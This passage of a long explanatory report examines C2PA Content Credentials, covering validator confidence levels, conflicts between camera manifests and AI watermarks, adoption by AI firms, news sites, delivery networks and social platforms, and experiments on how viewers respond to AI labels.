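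The signer in this attack acted correctly and the specification worked, so the fix is mostly up to whoever displays the record. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where in the picture the edit happened and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. A viewer who sees that AI changed a patch of sky can then judge whether it matters. They also want social media platforms to let users download the complete manifest, since a short label in a feed can't include this detail. In the longer term, photographers could register their manifests in a shared store, so that viewers could trace a later version marked as AI back to the signed original.

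### What Microsoft means by high confidence

Most checking tools rely on one kind of evidence. Young and colleagues asked what a validator could conclude from three: a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Their answer depends on favourable conditions, in which Microsoft generates and signs the content on its own secure servers, adds the watermark, computes the fingerprint, and keeps databases linking both to a stored copy of the manifest.

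A validator then tries each method in turn. The file's own manifest may match, fail to match or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible outcomes. For example, the watermark may lead to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, or the database may not respond. The researchers list 60 combinations that attacks and errors could produce, and sort them by how much confidence they justify.

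| Confidence | Combinations | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file exactly matches its own manifest (16), or exactly matches a stored manifest that the watermark leads to (4) |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the file doesn't match it |
| Lowest | 18 | Neither a manifest nor a watermark gives a usable result, but the fingerprint resembles a registered one |
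| None | 12 | None of the three gives a usable result |

High confidence here means only that the file is the one somebody signed and that the statements are the ones the signer made. Microsoft can vouch for the statements' accuracy only when it generated and signed the content itself. A result for anyone else's content can receive the highest rating and still mislead in any of the ways already described.

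The watermark route requires the file to match the stored manifest's hash exactly, so a photograph that a social network has compressed falls in the low group even if its watermark leads to the right manifest. The researchers require an exact match because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without disturbing the watermark or the fingerprint.

They recommend that public tools display only high-confidence results, or at least clearly separate them from the rest. They warn against relying on a watermark or fingerprint alone, and against showing unsigned metadata such as EXIF dates. They also think an ordinary camera or recorder without secure hardware can't support high confidence, even if it adds a manifest. They would give weaker signals to forensic investigators, who know how such signals fail.

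This policy disadvantages people with genuine pictures and poor equipment. Young and colleagues acknowledge that a witness to an atrocity may have no provenance tools, and suggest that validators may need to display inconclusive results as signed records become more common. The Decoder found it unclear whether Microsoft would follow its own recommendations.

The list of 60 combinations omits a case of conflicting signals, in which a file matches its own manifest but its watermark leads to a different record. Under the described procedure, the validator stops once the manifest matches and has no need to look for a watermark.

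### A camera's manifest and an AI watermark

A valid manifest could record that a camera took a picture even though software detects an AI generator's watermark in the pixels. Nemecek and colleagues built a check for this kind of conflict. It classifies a picture as an "authenticated fake" if the manifest is valid and doesn't disclose AI, but the detector finds the watermark.

The check classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with the conflict. The researchers had first compressed or cropped some of those pictures, or simulated a screenshot of them. The detector was unlikely to confuse marked and unmarked files. An unmarked picture should match about 128 of the watermark's 256 bits by chance, typically give or take 8, and the researchers required 192 matches to count a picture as marked. In every marked picture, including the altered ones, the detector read at least 90%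 of the bits correctly.

However, all the pictures in the experiment came from a generator. The test measured whether the rule catches synthetic pictures with incomplete manifests, but it could not measure how often the rule would wrongly flag real photographs, which can acquire the same conflict in several ordinary ways.

| History | Is the camera record accurate? | Does the watermark correctly indicate AI? |
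|---|---|---|
| Someone had an AI picture signed as a capture, through a stolen key or a faulty camera | No | Yes |
| A camera photographed a screen or poster showing an AI picture | Yes | Yes, for what was on the screen or poster |
| The camera's own AI features changed the picture before signing | Incomplete | Yes, for those changes |
| An editor used AI on a real photograph, and the next program didn't record it | Yes, for the original | Yes, for the edit |
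| Someone copied a watermark onto a real photograph, and another program signed the result | Yes, for the original | No |
| The validator recovered a manifest that belongs to a similar photograph | Yes, for the other photograph | Possibly |
| The watermark detector made an error | Yes | No |

The hard binding can narrow the possible explanations for a watermark. If the file matches the camera's own manifest, nobody has changed the pixels since the camera signed them, so any watermark was already there. This rules out editing or forgery after signing and leaves a false capture, a photographed AI picture, the camera's own processing or a detector error. If the active manifest comes from an editing program instead, the watermark could have been added at any earlier stage, and the validator has to rely on what each program recorded. If the manifest came from a lookup and the hash doesn't match,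 the validator should first check whether it has the right record.

The likelihood of a detector error depends on the tool. At the 0.1% false positive rate that Google used in its comparison of watermarking methods, a platform checking a million genuine camera photographs would find about 1,000 false conflicts. These could easily outnumber the AI pictures with false camera records. A stricter setting, like the one Nemecek and colleagues used, would produce almost no false conflicts of this kind but would still flag real photographs with a little AI editing.

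Neither simple answer is therefore safe. A badge reading "captured with a camera" hides the most important finding about the file, and a label reading "fake" would be wrong for several of the histories. A validator can responsibly report both findings and attribute each to its source:

> The signer recorded that a camera took this picture on 23 September. Software also detected a watermark that a company adds to the output of its AI tools. These findings may conflict, and the file alone does not show why.

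If the file matches the camera's own manifest, the validator can report that any watermark was present when the camera signed the file. It should give the detector's error rate, show any recorded edits and thumbnails, and mark the file for human review. A picture editor can then ask the photographer for the shots taken just before and after, which could quickly reveal the edge of a monitor or a poster's frame.

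## Which companies have adopted Content Credentials, and do the credentials reach viewers?

These checks can start only if the viewer's file still contains the credential. For the viewer to see it, the maker of a camera, editing program or AI tool has to write the credential, the publisher and its delivery network have to keep it, and a platform or browser has to show it. A company can do one of these things without the others, and it can join C2PA without doing any of them.

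C2PA's main adoption figure doesn't clearly separate members from users. In February 2026 the coalition announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications of Content Credentials". *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2026) also gives a figure of more than 6,000, but as the initiative's membership. A newspaper counts as a member whether or not it has ever signed a picture, so the number is better evidence of interest than of use. By mid-May, only 31 companies had a product that had passed the Conformance Program, but conformance is optional, so that figure undercounts users. Neither figure measures how many pictures still carry a credential when people view them.

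### AI tools, editing programs and phones

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 generator in 2024 and joined C2PA's steering committee that May. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it had passed the Conformance Program. It had also started embedding SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI intends the watermark as a backup for images that have lost their Content Credentials.

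On the same day, OpenAI opened a preview of a public tool that checks for both the credential and the watermark. OpenAI added audio in July, when it began putting SynthID in sound made with its tools, and announced on 5 October that it was extending the work to text in the European Union. According to OpenAI, the tool also accepts PDFs. It covers only OpenAI's own output, so it gives the same result for a picture from another company's generator as for a photograph from a camera.

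The tool reports each mark separately. A sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows an image with a trusted credential but no detectable watermark. If the tool finds neither mark, OpenAI draws no conclusion. Its help page lists possible reasons: the image may predate the marks or come from a product that doesn't add them, a website may have deleted the metadata, or cropping and compression may have damaged the watermark.

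Coverage has had gaps even within OpenAI's products. The company stated that all videos from Sora, its video generator, carried C2PA metadata. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of downloaded videos that found the metadata only in those without the visible Sora watermark. The post describes the practical harm as small because free websites will delete the metadata anyway. One person ran the test, but anyone with a file and a validator could check for the metadata.

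Google also writes Content Credentials into images from Gemini. Meta, which joined the steering committee in September 2024, did not appear to be adding them to pictures and videos from its Meta AI site in March 2026. Instead, it recorded the IPTC's digital source type in ordinary, unsigned metadata, using the same value that a C2PA manifest would hold.

Adobe's Photoshop adds credentials automatically, according to The Verge, and the design service Canva signs some of what its users export. Unlike most AI tools, Google's Pixel 10 phones record a source type for every picture, not only for those that AI has made or changed. IPTC notes that ordinary photographs get the value "computational capture", and that Google puts this value only in the signed manifest, so software that reads only the ordinary IPTC fields will miss it.

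### What arrives on news sites

News organisations have a strong reason to sign their material, to show that it is genuine, and some now do so routinely. IPTC reported that at a meeting in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said that it had been using C2PA in production for a year. According to IPTC, the BBC, the Associated Press, ITV and the European Broadcasting Union are among the backers of a project called Stamping Your Content. These backers may not yet be signing what they publish.

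The best independent measure comes from Metawatch, a crawler that the IPTC has run over news publishers' websites since May 2026. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) describes the method. The crawler works through a chosen list of sites, which had grown to 554 by November. For up to 20 of the most recent articles on each site, it fetches the lead picture and checks it for embedded metadata, including a C2PA manifest.

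IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives the results up to July, and IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) those of the November crawl.

| Crawl in 2026 | Pictures with a manifest | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | 4 | 0.09% |
| 3 June | 5 | 0.10% |
| 15 June | 15 | 0.22% |
| 1 July | 15 of 6,845 | 0.22% |
| 1 November | About 40 of 7,350 | 0.54% |

The November count is calculated from the percentage. The share has more than doubled since July, but the numbers are small, and one publisher changing its software can add up to 20 pictures in a month. The list of publishers also grew during the year.

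The sample probably shows a higher share of pictures with metadata than a count of every picture on a page would, because lead pictures are the most likely to have come from an agency with their details intact. The sample may also miss signed work. The crawler checks only the picture file, so it doesn't find a manifest that a publisher keeps in a separate file or a database. It ignores video, which is what many broadcasters sign. Some sites also serve crawlers a different version of a page from the one readers see. Each site contributes at most 20 pictures, so a small local site counts for as much as a newspaper with millions of readers.

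Few of the signed pictures appear to be photographs that a newsroom vouched for. In July, OpenAI had signed six of the 15, the IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, while no camera maker or news publisher had signed any. Four of the pictures were on the IPTC's own website, and the rest on sites such as Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, The Astana Times in Kazakhstan and Mauriactu in Mauritania. Most likely, small publishers used AI illustrations or design templates and put the files online without processing them, which left the tool's record in place. The New York Times belongs to the Content Authenticity Initiative and is among the publishers that Metawatch follows, but it is not on the July list.

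The November figures point the same way. IPTC's *Digital Source Type* counts the source types in the manifests that the crawler found. Twelve entries declared a picture made by AI, six declared AI editing, and one recorded an ordinary camera capture. None declared "computational capture", the type used by the Pixel 10, so the sample showed no sign of that phone, which signs by default. The roughly 40 manifests had only 26 entries between them, and one picture can have several, so at least 14 manifests declared no source type. Some of those may belong to real photographs.

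A manifest can also arrive but fail validation. In July, 13 of the 15 pictures passed. One of the other two had an expired certificate, and the other was changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery network compresses a picture again. In November, IPTC (2026) found signed pictures with four of its own recent articles, and its crawler classed all four as miscellaneous validation failures. IPTC doesn't give the cause, but even though it runs the measurement and knows the standard well, it had trouble keeping its own credentials valid.

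### Delivery networks

Large websites usually deliver pictures through a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies on servers around the world and often resizes them to fit each screen. Resizing breaks the hard binding, and many networks also drop the metadata.

Cloudflare was the first major content delivery network to let customers keep existing credentials when it resizes or converts a picture. It presents this as a solution for newsrooms that already use signing cameras and editing programs. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials*, the company describes the feature as "the option to not strip the metadata away". Customers have to choose that option. For pictures that Cloudflare hosts, somebody has to turn on a setting for the whole account, according to Cloudflare's documentation.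 A picture editor who cares about provenance may therefore have to rely on an engineer who has never heard of C2PA.

Content delivery networks explain only part of the missing metadata. IPTC's *CDN analysis* gives the share of the crawler's pictures on each network that still have any of the older IPTC metadata, such as a credit or a caption. The share was 7.4% for Cloudflare, 4.8% for Fastly, and about 12% for Akamai and for Amazon's CloudFront. For pictures with no identifiable network it was 12.8%. If every network matched that, the overall share would rise from about 10% to about 13%. This estimate is rough, since publishers that choose different networks may differ in other ways too. Still, most of the missing metadata seems to have been lost in the publishers' own systems or never entered.

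Publishers can keep credit metadata in their pictures. USA Today's pictures carried none in a 2019 study, but between 74% and 95% of its lead pictures carried it in the IPTC's first four 2026 samples. Over those four samples, though, nine publishers went from no metadata to some and 18 went from some to none. Credit lines have existed for decades and matter to publishers' contracts and photographers' incomes. If most newsrooms still lose them, Content Credentials, which are newer and more fragile, are unlikely to survive more often.

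### What happened to test uploads

Most people see pictures and videos on social media, so in 2025 two news organisations tested what the platforms do with marked AI content.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test of one video made with Sora. Reporters confirmed that the file had a credential naming OpenAI and marking the video as made with generative AI, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything to viewers, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which people see only if they open it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all sit on C2PA's steering committee, own several of the platforms.

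In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, reported an audit of how platforms label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

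Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) used the results to work out which signals each platform reads.

| Platform | Connection with C2PA | Labelled, March 2026 | Signals it appeared to read |
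|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Microsoft, its owner, is a founder | 67% | C2PA, but not the IPTC field |
| Pinterest | Announced in April 2025 that it would use the standard for AI images | 67% | The IPTC field, and C2PA as OpenAI writes it |
| YouTube | Google, its owner, is on the steering committee | About 50% | C2PA from OpenAI, but not the IPTC field |
| TikTok | General member at the time | About a third | Not the IPTC field |
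| Instagram | Meta, its owner, is on the steering committee | 15 of 105 (14%) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67% because each recognised content from only two of the three companies. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but not Google's, because Google follows a different version of the C2PA specification with more complex assertions. Two thirds is the expected score if Indicator used the three tools about equally. A platform that combined LinkedIn's software with Pinterest's could have labelled nearly everything in the test. The IPTC suggests that AI companies write the source type in both places, which would be a small change.

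Both audits tested the easiest case, because they used content from companies that mark their output and uploaded it without removing the marks. They also didn't measure how much of the AI content on each platform lacks a label. One unlabelled TikTok video, in which a voice like Trump's berated his cabinet, had more than three million views within days, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025).

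TikTok's own numbers are much larger. C2PA (2026) announced in July that the company had moved up from general member to the steering committee and had labelled more than three billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total includes content labelled using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and labels that creators add themselves. C2PA doesn't give the share for each, so the total doesn't show how many credentials TikTok reads. The announcement also doesn't mention whether viewers can open the underlying record.

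A label also gives viewers less information than a credential. A platform can read a manifest and replace it with a two-word label, so viewers cannot see who signed the file or which part AI changed. None of the platforms in the Post's test let users see the original data.

### Why the platforms show so little

The companies have given few reasons in public. Google told the Post that adoption will take time and that the work is ongoing. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first audit and said, without going on the record, that labelling is a work in progress. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally and don't display it.

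In 2024 Meta began labeling Facebook and Instagram pictures "Made with AI" if they had AI metadata. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had edited in Photoshop, and Meta changed it to "AI info". Digitpatrox, a technology site, describes the current label as tiny text under the account name that is sometimes replaced by a song title. Users have to open a menu to read the details, and the label may not appear at all on the desktop site.

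A photographer whose work is wrongly labeled can complain to an audience, but people who post unlabeled fakes have no reason to complain, and most viewers never find out. A company that responds to complaints will therefore tend to label too little, even if nobody there intends it.

To pass on a working credential, a platform also has to store extra data, sign each compressed version and answer questions about the results, while the benefits go to viewers, photographers and whichever site the picture reaches next. Google and Meta have a further conflict of interest, because each runs a platform and also offers tools for making AI pictures and videos. Prominent warnings on what those tools produce may not help to promote them.

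Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, asked the companies to make any technical obstacles public so that others could help solve them. Some obstacles are real. Pinterest fails to read Google's records because of an incompatibility between two versions of a complicated standard, which the coalition keeps revising. But a company that fails to label its own generator's output on its own platform controls both systems, so the standard is a poor excuse. Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to do this but need the will. Four of the five platforms made gains in five months, which suggests that he is at least partly right. New laws, especially in California and the European Union, are meant to change the incentives.

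### Checking without the platform's help

A viewer who doesn't trust the labels can download a picture and run it through a checking tool, but if the platform has deleted the manifest, a C2PA validator has nothing to read. The tool may still find a watermark. Indicator looked for such detectors in August 2026, found them for six of 13 companies, and fooled five of the six.

Many people would rather ask a chatbot whether a video is real than check its credentials, and the chatbot may not look for them either. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports a test of chatbots on Sora videos by NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. Even when Sora's visible watermark was intact, ChatGPT failed to identify 7.5% of the videos as fake and xAI's Grok failed on 30%, while Google's Gemini identified them all.

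For now, people who want to check a picture's Content Credentials on a web page mostly need an add-on. Support in browsers and operating systems would let them check a picture wherever it appears, without extra steps. Apple's Photos app can display Apple's own reference images, but these aren't Content Credentials.

### What can a viewer infer from a missing credential?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a C2PA manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from a missing one. This is almost exactly right at current levels of adoption.

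Suppose a viewer looks at 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake and 900 are genuine. No fake has a credential, and 0.22% of the genuine pictures do, which is about two of them. Of the 998 pictures without a credential, 100 are fake, so the chance that any one of them is fake is 10.02%, up from 10%. The missing credential multiplies the odds of a fake by about 1.002, which is 1 divided by the share of genuine pictures that arrive without a credential.

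| Genuine pictures that arrive with a credential | A missing credential multiplies the odds of a fake by | Chance of a fake, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 1.002 | 10.02% |
| 0.54% | 1.005 | 10.05% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 90% | 10 | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 92% |

The first two rows use the IPTC's figures for news sites. These figures are probably too high for genuine photographs, because many of the signed pictures were labelled as involving AI.

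The share that matters is the share of genuine pictures that reach viewers with their credentials, which depends on both signing and delivery. If photographers signed 95% of genuine pictures and 95% of those credentials survived, that share would be about 90%. If every camera signed its pictures but only 1% of the credentials survived, the multiplier would be 1.01. On a platform that deletes every credential, as all eight did with the Post's video, it is exactly 1.

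The calculation also changes if some fakes have credentials. Honest users of OpenAI's and Google's tools produce pictures with a signed record of their AI origin. Suppose 20 of the 100 fakes have such a record, and about five of the 900 genuine pictures have one from a camera. The pictures with no record then include 80 fakes and 895 genuine pictures, so the chance of a fake falls from 10% to about 8%. As long as AI companies sign more reliably than photographers do, a missing credential is very weak evidence that a picture is real. C2PA's advice to treat unsigned content cautiously may be sensible for other reasons, but a missing credential is almost no reason for doubt.

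A missing credential can be informative if, for example, a broadcaster signs every clip on its own website and the site preserves the signatures. An unsigned file that supposedly came straight from that site is then suspect. A missing credential does not make a copy from a social network suspect, because the genuine clip would have lost its credential there too.

High adoption would bring a different error. Suppose 90% of genuine photographs arrive with a credential, but those taken on phones more than a few years old never do. The multiplier of 10 is then correct on average but wrong for photographs from old phones, where the right multiplier is 1. A viewer usually can't make that correction, because the phone's model is one of the details the missing credential would have recorded.

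## How do people react to provenance labels?

Most of the evidence on what people infer about a picture from its credential comes from survey experiments. The most detailed one on records like C2PA's is by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They asked 595 people in the United States and Britain to judge nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, seven with pictures and two with videos.

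Participants rated every post twice, first in an ordinary feed and then in one where an icon on each picture opened a panel with its history. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the picture to give reliable information and how much they agreed with a claim about what it showed. Most of the claims came from the fact-checking site Snopes, so the researchers knew which were true.

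Provenance history helped people recognise manipulated media. Trust in deceptive composites, made by combining pictures, fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points. For one kind of composite, agreement with the false claim fell from 3.09 to about 2.2, where 1 was the correct answer.

About half of the participants saw a feed in which some records had faults. A record was "incomplete" if someone had edited the file in a program that didn't update its history, and "invalid" if someone had tampered with the history. The table shows how much ratings changed on average after people saw the records.

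| Record | True claim: trust | True claim: agreement | False claim: trust | False claim: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The rows cover different posts, and everyone saw the ordinary feed first, so some of the change may come from seeing a post twice. A comparison of one honest news picture avoids both problems, because some participants saw it with an invalid record and others with a normal one. The change in trust was 1.13 points lower among those who saw the invalid record.

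Ordinary compression can invalidate an authentic picture's provenance record, so this experiment supports C2PA's advice not to display information from a manifest that fails validation. Two of the researchers worked for Adobe and one for the BBC, both founders of C2PA, so they had no obvious motive to find that C2PA records could discredit honest journalism.

### Noticing, understanding, believing and sharing

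A label can fail because viewers don't notice it, misunderstand it, understand it but still believe a false claim, or stop believing the claim but share the post anyway. Later experiments have mostly tested short labels rather than full provenance records, and few have measured all four outcomes.

People can overlook labels. Feng and colleagues showed participants the icon beforehand and scrolled the feed to each post in turn, but some participants said they would have missed the icon without the introduction. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues put a small banner below each picture, and some respondents also admitted to overlooking it at first. Neither team measured how often people overlooked the labels, and people scrolling through a real feed probably miss more.

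In Feng and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their understanding of the records at 4.11 out of 5, but some of their written comments showed misunderstandings. One participant praised the change of colour for indicating a problem "with the image", when it indicated a problem with the record. Another took the name Adobe in the panel to mean that someone had manipulated the picture. People's own ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether they have understood a credential.

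A short label is easier to understand. *It Works When It Works*, a preprint on political images, reports two experiments in which AI labels led people to believe that humans had played a smaller part in making a picture, whether or not AI had made it. So the viewers understood the labels but could not tell when they were wrong.

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post containing a misleading AI-generated picture, with or without a label. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A fall of 0.25 would move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to below about 60% of it.

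Because every picture in these experiments was misleading, any fall in belief counted as an improvement, so they couldn't show whether labels help people separate true claims from false ones or just make them suspicious. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* with 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States. Each person judged 24 posts as true or false, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated picture.

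The "AI-Generated" label helped people slightly in judging false claims with AI pictures, which they got right 84.9% of the time with the label and 82.1% without it. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Participants seemed to take the label as a sign that a claim was false and its absence as a sign that it was true.

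The researchers combined these results into a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where 0 means no better than chance. The score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. These average scores correspond to accepting about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. People did very slightly worse with labels, and the difference only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

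In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-Generated" label made people believe the claim less but had no significant effect on whether they said they would share, like or comment on the post.

*Made with AI* (2025) combines an analysis of TikTok engagement after AI disclosure with six experiments and finds that disclosure reduces engagement. A post by the communications agency Sherlock Communications, *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, reports 7% to 8% fewer likes, apparently from the same research. *Made with AI* attributes the fall to a weaker emotional bond with creators, who seem to viewers to have made less effort, and not to worries about manipulation. A drop in likes on TikTok is therefore poor evidence that labels protect people from deception.

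| Outcome | What survey experiments measured | Measured on a real platform in these studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Only comments from people who missed the label | No |
| Understanding | Self-ratings, and beliefs about how someone made the picture | No |
| Believing | Ratings of claims, pictures and events | No |
| Sharing and liking | Stated intentions | Yes, engagement on TikTok |

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) notes that losing engagement also gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Instagram has responded by making some accounts built around AI-generated people ineligible for recommendations unless they add a label, according to Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*.

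### Process labels and harm labels

Process labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while harm labels, such as "misleading" or "false", warn that it may deceive. Wittenberg and colleagues designed experiments to compare the two.

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Generated | 1 | −0.14 |
| False | 1 | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | 1 | −0.27 |
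| Misleading, and digitally altered | 2 | −0.28 |
| Misleading, and AI-generated | 2 | −0.34 |

The label "Manipulated" reduced belief significantly more than "AI-Generated" did, but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could have been due to chance. In the first experiment, the labels that didn't mention AI also reduced people's stated willingness to share. Adding a warning to a process label helped, but by less than the two separate effects combined. Process labels were better at explaining how someone had made the picture. In the second experiment, people rated "AI-Generated" 0.65 standard deviations more helpful for understanding this than "Misleading".

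A German experiment found no difference in belief between AI pictures labeled "AI-generated" and those labeled "Misleading". Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each and asked whether the events in the pictures had really happened. The first label reduced belief in AI pictures by 0.27 standard deviations and the second by 0.28. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the two groups received much of the same information.

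The choice of label also depends on what a platform can know. Software can produce a process label from the digital source type in a manifest, but a manifest can't reliably show whether content is misleading, since the signer may intend to mislead. Before a platform applies a "misleading" label, someone has to check the claim, which takes time and exposes the platform to accusations of bias.

A harm label can also cover genuine photographs with false captions, which a process label can't flag. A process label on an AI illustration of a true story can make people doubt the story. Process labels therefore suit a platform that wants to inform people about all AI content, while harm labels suit a smaller set of posts that someone has examined.

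### Do pictures without a label gain trust?

People who see labels on some AI pictures may assume that the unlabeled ones are real, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues' study focused on this effect. Each participant in the label groups saw six real photographs and six AI pictures, and only three of the AI pictures had labels.

People who saw labels believed unlabelled pictures slightly more, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase was about a fifth the size of the drop in belief that labels caused for AI pictures. Belief in unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, which is an improvement because the events shown had happened. Belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, too little to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

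As a rough estimate from these figures, labelling would backfire if a platform labelled less than about 11% of its AI pictures. This assumes that belief falls by 0.091 for each AI picture labelled and rises by 0.011 for each one missed. Using the overall gain of 0.019 instead raises the threshold to about 17%. Instagram labelled 14% of the marked test posts in Indicator's March 2026 audit, so a platform could plausibly label too few AI pictures for its viewers to benefit. However, the gain may shrink when labels are rare, because people who hardly ever see a label are less likely to read anything into its absence.

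Höltervennhoff and colleagues also found signs of misplaced trust. When a third of the labels in a feed were wrong, participants were worse at rejecting false claims with AI pictures than people who saw only correct labels, probably because some of those pictures had no label. Participants could barely detect the errors. In the group with wrong labels, 72% thought they had seen unlabelled AI pictures, but so did 67% of the group with correct labels.

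One possible remedy is to mark genuine content too. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which fact-check warnings on some news headlines made people trust unmarked headlines more. Adding "Verified" labels to some true headlines removed that effect, presumably because unmarked headlines then looked unchecked rather than approved. A label such as "captured with a camera" might do the same for photographs, but few genuine photographs currently carry a credential that would justify it.

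### Meta's change from "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's experience in 2024 illustrates how hard it is to use a process label for partly edited pictures. That May, it began labelling content "Made with AI" after its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, criticised its policy on manipulated media. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta says it found that even minor AI edits were triggering the label, which surprised many creators.

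Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found Meta's "Made with AI" label on one of his pictures. The picture showed a basketball game he had photographed some 40 years earlier, according to Passionfruit, a website about online creators. The Jerusalem Post reports that he suspected Photoshop processing had triggered the label. If so, Meta's software may have read the file correctly. But a viewer could reasonably have concluded from the label that the game never took place.

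On 1 July Meta announced that it was changing its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* quotes Meta as saying that the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations" and didn't always give enough context. Many photographers were not satisfied. Users who clicked on the new label still saw the words "made with AI", followed by an explanation that the picture might be entirely generated or just edited, according to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*.

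By May 2026, the label explanation on Instagram read "Content in this post may have been modified with AI", according to EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*. Meta had replaced a label that claimed too much, but the new wording is so vague that it applies to both a photograph with a corrected sky and an entirely fabricated video.

It is unclear whether viewers understand "AI info" better, because the main experiments on belief in labelled pictures tested "AI-generated" and various warnings instead. Meta could make a finer distinction, since its help page describes separate signals for content that AI created and content that AI modified, such as a picture whose size or colour was changed with an AI editing tool.

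Viewers respond differently to "AI-enhanced" and "AI-generated" labels. In two experiments with 325 and 371 participants, described in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer showed people Instagram profiles with content labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that both AI labels reduced engagement, even though the content was identical, but that the drop was significantly smaller for "AI-enhanced". A photographer who has used AI to tidy a background could therefore benefit from a more precise label.

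### Why the studies disagree

Experimental results conflict most on whether labels change belief. Wittenberg and Pawelczyk and their colleagues found that labels clearly reduced belief in AI pictures, while *It Works When It Works* reports that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. The Debrief, a news site, describes an experiment on science posts with more than 400 participants in which AI labels made misinformation seem more credible and made correct information seem less credible.

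The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event in a picture had happened. An AI label is relevant to that because the picture may be the only evidence for the event. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked whether the post's claim was true, which people may judge from general knowledge regardless of the picture, and they found a smaller benefit from labels.

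Text is a different case because readers can assess an argument without knowing who wrote it. In an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. One group saw a label attributing the message to an AI model, another saw one attributing it to a human expert, and a third saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

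Labels seem to affect whether people think a text is accurate. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. The label reduced belief in headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a human or AI had written them, because people assumed that AI had produced them entirely. They found no increase in trust in unlabelled headlines, unlike the studies of pictures.

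Differences in sampling may explain some of the remaining differences in results. Most of these experiments recruited volunteers from online panels, who may know more about AI than other people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a random sample of British adults to address this problem and also found that labels reduced the perceived accuracy of text. Dates matter too, since Wittenberg and colleagues did their research in 2023, when fewer people had used AI image generators.

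### What a label would have to show

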